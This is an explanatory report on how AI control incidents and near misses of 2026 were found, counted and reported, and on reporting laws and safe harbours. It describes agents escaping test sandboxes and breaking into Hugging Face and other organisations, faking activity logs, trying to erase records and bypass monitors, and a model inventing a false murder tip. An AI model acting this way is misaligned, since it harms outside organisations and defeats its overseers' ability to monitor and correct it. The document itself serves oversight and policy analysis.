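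AISI found fault with both its own instructions and the agents. Errors in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's test is the best evidence that the model matters, because it compared several models on the same challenge. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs were not fully independent, since later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, but the difference is still large. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is equally good evidence that the set-up matters.

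Both explanations fit in the same event tree. The agent's attempt to leave the exercise is the initiating event, and the open internet connection is a missing barrier. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. They also would not have happened if the model had stayed within its task. The repairs differ because a laboratory can close an internet connection in its own tests, but a model keeps its tendencies wherever it is used.

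Most of these findings come from organisations investigating their own models or tests. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how its agents behaved.

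An independent review would be especially useful for testing Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That view is plausible for break-ins, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness to a murder without having been told to attack anything.

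## How are AI near misses found and counted?

Known AI near misses come from developers' own records, from posts and news stories, and from evaluators, affected companies and employees who noticed something odd. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents while they were still attacking, but Anthropic learned about a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened. Other near misses have probably gone unnoticed.

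### Searching old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had AI agents search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. By July 24 it had identified three incidents across six runs. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

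The search left out some transcripts it should have included. One of them contained the fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Until then, the company had dated its earliest incidents to April.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subagents (agents that do part of another agent's job), and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

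Finding all four again is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The initial scan also dropped transcripts with no sign of internet access, so the search would have missed an agent that cheated without leaving its sandbox. And the result covers only incidents as severe as the break-ins; later in September, Anthropic found the false murder tip in its test logs.

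The apparent rate of such events also depends on which transcripts are searched. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, although the models' behaviour is the same in both. Most of the extra transcripts came from settings where a break-in was much less likely. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude was told to attack something and had an open internet connection.

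Anthropic had to search old transcripts because it had checked so few of them at the time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample was 1%. The chance that it included at least one of the seven runs would have been:

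1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.07

A sample is fine for measuring common behaviour, but it will usually miss something that happened in only seven runs.

A detector also doesn't help if people dismiss its warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with the June alert about the package service.

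### What people post on X

Developers' searches of their tests reveal little about what happens to ordinary users. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from AISI, searches X for such cases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want. The paper also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

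The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest out of 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how many posts from between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 were left at each stage.

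| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the quick screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and that scheming or related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. The highest score was 8, given to one incident in which an agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer of a popular Python library after he rejected its proposed code.

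To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with the experts' combined scores was 0.77, so it seems about as reliable a judge as a person. But the experts and Claude saw only the posts, so they couldn't tell whether the events had happened as described. Users can fake a screenshot, though not a shared conversation link, and they can leave out what they told the model beforehand. The researchers accept that some reports may be false and compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Such reports can be worth collecting even if nobody can verify each one.

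The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Some coverage, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), emphasised that the figure had almost doubled, but the increase looked more dramatic because June had been quiet. July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was slightly below the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The record of 11.3 a day came in the 30 days to August 7.

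Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains why the Observatory thinks its figures are too low. For an incident to be counted, someone has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it on X. Most people who did so this year were software developers using AI at work. If an agent successfully deceives its user, the user won't know there is anything to post about. However, publicity about the Hugging Face breach in July may have prompted people to post about incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

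Most of the recorded incidents caused no significant harm, and many were not close to causing any. In one, an Australian gym member's agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. The agent acted without its user's knowledge, so the case is evidence of a tendency that could matter elsewhere. But counting it the same as an attack on a company's servers would misleadingly suggest that the two were equally close to disaster.

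### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that journalists prefer events that are novel, emotional or deadly, so the databases underrepresent technical misbehaviour that hurt nobody, a category that includes most near misses. Incidents can also take days, weeks or months to appear in the databases. The AI Incident Database publishes roundups that each cover two or three months.

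Sidhu and colleagues note that the database also accepts submissions from the public and runs a leaderboard to encourage them. This should improve its coverage, but a few enthusiastic contributors could make incidents appear more common. The database is much more useful for looking up past incidents than for estimating how often they happen.

Combining the databases doesn't solve the problem, because some of their entries are derived from one another. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry based on a news story about the Observatory's July figures. It represents more than 300 events that the Observatory had already counted. Adding the two totals would count those events twice, once individually and once as a single entry.

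### Evaluators, victims and staff

Independent evaluators have found events that developers missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the evaluator Irregular uncovered a case in which OpenAI's models, given internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. Irregular had also built the exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 made the same error. If the two cases had a common cause, only someone who saw both developers' lists would know, because each list would contain only one of the cases.

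People with no access to a developer's systems can sometimes find traces of what its agents did. In September, Reuters described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that searching for public traces like these could let independent researchers and charities help detect a loss of control, although public information has limits.

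The organisations that agents attack are a less dependable source. Hugging Face detected its attackers, but two of the companies that Claude broke into did not notice the intrusion, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing happened.

Developers may also know little about what people do with open-weight models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue for collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, including the companies that build products with it.

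Employees and users also notice incidents that automated monitors miss. In a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many of these were presumably ordinary service faults, which customers notice quickly. The share could be quite different for an agent that hides what it is doing, and the study could not include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Still, a developer that relied only on monitors would probably miss many incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

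### "Tens of thousands" of episodes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described agents that escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to bypass monitors. The cases came from internal tests and real use, and included failed attempts. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

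This total mixes completed control incidents, near misses and test results that show only a hazard. Mills's sources said that some of the testing resembled *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but she gives no percentage. If 90% of 30,000 cases came from such tests, there would be 3,000 that nobody had tried to provoke, compared with 27,000 if only 10% did.

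The total also depends on what counts as one case, so it is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from the July breach, so counting each action as a case would almost reach the tens of thousands from that breach alone. Nothing suggests that the investigators counted this way.

Mills adds that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour could produce tens of thousands of cases. She cites the 1.5% of impossible-task runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox. At that rate, 20,000 cases would require about 1.3 million runs, all on tasks with no permitted solution. So the companies must have done more runs than that, counted several cases per run, or included other kinds of misbehaviour that are more common. The report is good evidence that the companies have a large backlog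 to investigate, but very weak evidence about how often their models misbehave.

The order in which investigators work through the backlog will also affect the figures. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said it was prioritising cases by severity and effect on third parties, while also examining milder problems such as spam-like activity. The average severity of its confirmed cases may therefore fall over time even if its agents don't change.

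### What should a record contain?

A useful record has enough detail for someone else to work out how close the event came to a particular harm. The table uses Claude Mythos 5's malicious package as an example.

| What to record | The PyPI incident |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Task and permissions | Find hidden information in a fictional company's systems; told it had no internet access, but given no limits on where to look |
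| Safeguards | Usual cyber safeguards off; the model's safety training in place |
| Exposure | One of 141,006 runs searched; the number of runs of this exercise would be more informative |
| Step reached | 15 systems installed the package, and the model entered a security company's database |
| What stopped it | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, too late to prevent the break-in |
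| How found | Transcript search on July 24, 2026 |
| Logs | Full transcript kept, and a version published |

The model version has to be exact, because an early version may behave differently from the one that customers get. The January break-in, for example, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Permissions should include both what the agent could do and what its instructions allowed. The difference between the two was a large part of the cause of the PyPI incident.

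An event can be placed on an event tree if the report records which step it reached and what stopped it. Recording only that "no harm occurred" would not be enough, since that could describe an agent that a monitor blocked at the first attempt or one that gained control of a server and then stopped on its own.

Investigators also need to mark which parts of a record are established and which are guesses. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". Anthropic's July account of what its models believed was partly a guess. The company could correct it because it had kept the transcripts, not just a written summary of its July interpretation, and could rerun the models from the middle of them.

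Logs should include the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving organisational details, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the organisation believed were in place. They warn that agents' existing memory systems may not keep enough information to trace an incident, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. Some agents in OpenAI's training tried to erase or alter records, so developers need to store logs where agents can't change them.

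### Comparing one month with another

Even complete records will produce misleading trends if people count incidents inconsistently. Anthropic counts its seven runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. AISI lists 19 separate actions from ten runs of a single test. AISI's method would give Anthropic a total much higher than four, while Anthropic's method might reduce AISI's total to close to one. Both methods are reasonable, but their counts can't be meaningfully combined in one graph.

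Merging duplicates also involves judgement. The Observatory groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that involve the same product and type of action within 60 days if the texts are similar enough. This method could count two users who lost files to the same coding agent as one incident, or count one user's story twice if people retold it in very different words. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand.

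A change in monitoring can affect the count much more than duplicates do. Suppose agents try to leave their sandboxes 1,000 times a month. A company reviews 10% of its transcripts and recognises half of the attempts in them, so it records 50. It then reviews every transcript with a better monitor that recognises 90% of attempts, and records 900. The count rises 18-fold even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

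One such change is a classifier Anthropic has introduced since July, which detects escape attempts in real time, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It should turn some would-be incidents into near misses. It will also make new events look milder than old ones, because it ends a run before anyone can see how far the agent would have gone.

Companies can correct for a new detector by running it on old transcripts, if they kept them. They can also estimate how many events they are missing by running two independent searches. If one search finds 40 events, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second search found half of the first search's events. It probably found about half of all events, which suggests a total of 60. Together the searches found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same events. That is a risk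 when AI models do the searching, since Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation also persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors.

Missing data on exposure, here the number of tasks people gave to agents, is the hardest problem to fix afterwards. Between the first and last months of their study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a 4.9-fold rise in incidents but only a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the quick screening. People's greater willingness to complain about AI therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the number of posts is a poor measure of the number of tasks. If tasks also rose about fivefold, the rate of incidents per task didn't change. Usage can grow quickly. Matias and Zhang note that Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September, soon had over four million users.

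A developer knows how many runs its agents carried out, so it can measure its own exposure. To get a reliable trend, it could apply the same detector to a random sample of runs every month and publish the sample size and the number of events. It could still use better detectors to find more events, as long as it left those extra events out of the trend. The sample would mostly capture common behaviour, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, because break-ins as rare as Anthropic's would hardly ever appear in it.

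## Who has to report AI near misses, and what makes people report?

Hardly anyone has to report an AI near miss. The EU and California require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027. With one narrow exception in the state laws, these duties apply only after harm has occurred. A US reactor operator, by contrast, must report a failed safety function even if nothing else goes wrong. The AI near misses of 2026 mostly became public because a developer, a victim, an evaluator or a journalist chose to publish them.

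### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

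- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event that leads to none of these is not a serious incident, however close it came.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, the first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The report should also describe any related patterns, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office may learn about near misses after a related accident.

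California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

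- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

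This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

California requires developers to report only one kind of near miss, deception by a model, because it is the only reportable category that doesn't require harm. The law exempts deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

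The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed that threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer with more efficient training methods could build an equally dangerous model with less computing, and the law encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the threshold.

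New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The law firm Davis Polk says the reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services.

An earlier version of the Act came closer to covering near misses. It required developers to report events with only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. But the governor thought the bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York therefore seems to have given up most of its near-miss reporting for consistency with California.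 Illinois has also adopted a framework like California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026).

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
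| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

All these deadlines start only when the developer notices an event. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired about seven months after the break-in.

The state reports will also contain little detail. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither state asks which barriers held or how many runs the developer had done.

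### One breach under two sets of rules

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July breach of Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

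The difference is partly deliberate. The EU's code has a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whereas California's lawmakers weakened a provision so that companies have to report hacking only when someone is physically hurt. Even in the EU, it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report, because the AI Act's own definition requires serious harm, and the theft of some code, credentials and data may not qualify.

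It is also unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the incident. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so the exclusion may not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it does. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the deception must still have shown a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether it did, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack.

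Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Its proposed trigger is conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The word "could" means the trigger would cover some near misses, but it would not cover the false murder tip, which bypassed no security, or an agent that took over OpenAI's own servers without threatening anyone else.

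Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, telling state agencies to send him recommendations by November 16. One of the recommendations was to cover whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. The order doesn't change the definition, since that would require amending the law.

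### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

The federal government became involved after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications in October. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

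The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guidance that defines control incidents and control near-misses. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want developers to set severity scores for incidents and near misses, and to give outsiders a way to report them. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies. The agencies are therefore inviting near-miss reports, which the state laws mostly don't require.

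The process was still developing in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated November 2, lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work. As Mission Local notes, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored what the task force says it "must" do.

The voluntary guidance could still become binding through the states. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would violate California law. New York's regulator will have a similar power to approve federal alternatives.

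### Why people keep quiet

Fines alone probably won't produce many reports. According to San Francisco Public Press, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per event, a tenth of the figure in the bill's original draft. The law defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that expected a disclosure to cost it $5 million in lawsuits would save money by staying silent, even if it were sure to be fined. EU fines are a stronger incentive because they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

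A company also has to consider whether somebody else will expose the incident. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI admitted responsibility. However, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July even though neither of the affected organisations it reached had noticed anything, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either. So the threat of fines or exposure can't fully explain why companies report. Anthropic may have wanted to give its own account first, or thought that other developers needed to know, or both.

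Before a company can decide whether to report a near miss, someone inside it has to speak up. Tjerk van der Schaaf, a Dutch researcher on human error, studied why workers in the chemical industry often don't. In a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering's 2004 volume on precursors, he and Lisette Kanse give four kinds of reasons: workers fear punishment or embarrassment, they accept the risk as part of the job, they think reporting is useless because managers will do nothing, or the form takes too long.

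In the AI cases known so far, people seem to have failed to report mainly because they accepted the risk. The OpenAI staff who dismissed the June alert about the package service apparently thought the agents were behaving normally for a hacking test. Nothing suggests that they were afraid to report it. A promise of immunity would not have helped, but a written rule that any agent with unexpected administrator access must be reported to a named person might have.

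### How US aviation gets pilots to confess

The best-known programme designed to reduce the fear of being punished for reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to run a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over, since it doesn't write the rules for pilots and can't punish them.

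A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong. An analyst may call for more detail. NASA then removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter with a date stamp, and adds the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or others who may be able to fix it.

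The date stamp is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident.
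- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA doesn't verify most reports to the system, can't order anyone to fix anything, and can't ask further questions once it has removed the names. The immunity also skews what people report, because a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has much more to gain from filing if they think a controller noticed.

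The anonymity in this design would be hard to copy for AI. Removing a pilot's name makes a report hard to trace because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only a handful of frontier AI developers in the country, anyone who followed the news could have guessed which company wrote an anonymous report about agents that escaped through a package service. Because anonymity would rarely last, a confidential system for AI would have to restrict who can read the reports.

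A pilot can describe the whole event from memory, but an engineer at an AI company may need transcripts that belong to the employer. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but that protection is designed for people who accuse their company of endangering the public. An engineer who merely thinks that an odd event would interest other laboratories needs a way to report it without making such an accusation. A NASA-style channel for individual engineers could fill that gap if companies agreed in advance what their staff may share.

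### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief argues that the current rules don't ensure that anyone reports, investigates or learns from incidents like the Hugging Face breach. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
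4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is easy to support after 2026, since the worst known incidents happened in tests. The fourth would also affect incentives, because staying silent would be much riskier for a developer if victims such as Hugging Face could identify the developer from the attack itself. The first, third and sixth recommendations are harder to get right.

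### Would regulators drown in near misses?

The obvious objection to mandatory near-miss reporting is that it would produce far too many reports. If a developer's monitor blocks 2,000 agent actions a day and an official needs five minutes to read about each one, that developer alone would create about 167 hours of reading a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people.

Nuclear regulators avoid this problem because their rules list the specific failures to report, and a first screening removes most of the reports. An AI rule could similarly require an individual report only when an agent gets past a real barrier without being told to, or affects a system outside its task. Developers could report blocked attempts as totals, along with the number of runs. California already has a suitable route for these totals, because it requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments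 of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A narrow list of reportable events would miss kinds that nobody has thought of yet. Voluntary reports can catch some of these. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other industries to argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although the state doesn't have to review their reports.

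The reporting deadline matters as much as the list of reportable events. Around July 5, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service, which would have been reportable under the rule suggested above. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 20, nine days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the break-in. Officials probably would not have acted within three days, but a report has little value as a warning if it can arrive after the accident.

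### Who should investigate?

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine how its agents behaved, but limited what they could look at. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and repaired them.

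Those limits left out much of what other developers would want to know. The agents' behaviour explains why they attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI excluded the subjects that would explain why the warnings in May and June didn't lead it to stop them. Anthropic gave METR wider access to its own incidents, which suggests that such limits are not always necessary. But as long as investigators need a company's permission, the company can choose the questions and may refuse access to anyone who insists on awkward ones.

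Mandatory investigations would need competent investigators who don't depend on the developer for future work. California has begun to prepare for independent auditing. Two laws that Newsom signed in September set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

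Auditors check whether a company's controls meet a standard, while incident investigators try to work out why something happened. Investigators need raw transcripts, interviews and often a chance to rerun the model, so investigating every blocked action would be wasteful. A sensible starting point would be to require an investigation whenever an agent compromises an outside system or gains administrator access that nobody gave it, even if no damage follows.

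### Protecting the report without excusing the event

A useful incident report contains the information a plaintiff's lawyer would want. Hoefer points out that it may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could be just as valuable to a regulator or prosecutor. A company that knows this may let its lawyers write the report, which will then probably be short and vague.

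A safe harbour could fix this by limiting how anyone can use a report against the company that filed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends such protection for developers who take part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that voluntary members could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith, which would give them a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing case.

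Protecting developers who report could let them escape responsibility for recklessness by confessing to it promptly. The aviation system avoids most of this problem by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from protection. These exclusions are awkward to apply to AI. If an agent breaks into a company's systems without anyone telling it to, the developer didn't intend the break-in, but it may have knowingly run the agent with internet access and its safeguards off.

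A better rule would protect the report but leave the event open to legal action. A court could not use the developer's written analysis as evidence, but a victim could still sue over the break-in and obtain the original logs. The protection should lapse if the developer reports late, hides facts or fails to make the repairs it promised. Some developers might still prefer silence, since this protects them less than full immunity would. GovAI's suggestion to pilot the idea first is sensible, because nobody knows how much protection AI companies need to report candidly.

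### Secrets and victims

Detailed reports can also help attackers. If a report explains how agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, attackers can copy the method until someone fixes the flaw. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state office that collects them must publish anonymised totals each year, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. This protects secrets, but other laboratories can't learn from a yearly total which flaw to look for. Regulators could send a technical warning to developers and the software's maintainer immediately, and publish the full account once the flaw is fixed.

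Confidentiality causes a different problem when an event has a victim. An aviation near miss that injures nobody usually leaves no one who urgently needs to be told. But an AI near miss can include a completed break-in, in which an agent has already copied a company's data. SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state, but its reporting section doesn't require the developer to tell the company. If Anthropic's break-ins had only been reported confidentially to the state, the affected organisations would not have known about them.

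KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent public disclosure rule for AI developers. Any safe harbour should therefore depend on the developer promptly telling everyone its agent affected. Such a rule would have helped the Philadelphia police only slightly, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the false tip. Anthropic notified them in early October, within about two weeks of finding it.

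## How could one AI event be scored as a precursor?

Analysts could score an AI event much as the NRC scores reactor events. They would choose the disaster they want to prevent, draw an event tree that leads to it, find the observed event on the tree, and multiply the probabilities that the remaining barriers would have failed. The result would be a conditional probability of catastrophe, the AI counterpart of the CCDP. Estimating those probabilities would be much harder than multiplying them, because people have rarely measured how often AI safeguards fail, and an AI agent may look for the weakest one.

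### Which disaster?

Every NRC score is a probability of the same end state, core damage, and AI scores also need one agreed end state. One candidate is California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of six harm levels. The lowest starts at one death, the third at 700 and the sixth, "globally catastrophic", at 500 million. Analysts would have to pick one level and use it for every score.

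It might be better to copy the reactor engineers more closely. They use core damage because it comes shortly before a public disaster and they understand how a plant gets there. Even after core damage, the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that could play the same role for AI, in which people at a developer can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop what AI systems are doing to its code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Engineers could productively debate how an agent might bring this about, but they have much less basis for discussing how it would then kill millions of people.

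This end state doesn't cover criminals who use an obedient model, so misuse would need its own end state and tree. The example below continues to a catastrophe, which makes it easier to see how much depends on the last step.

### Drawing the tree and placing the event

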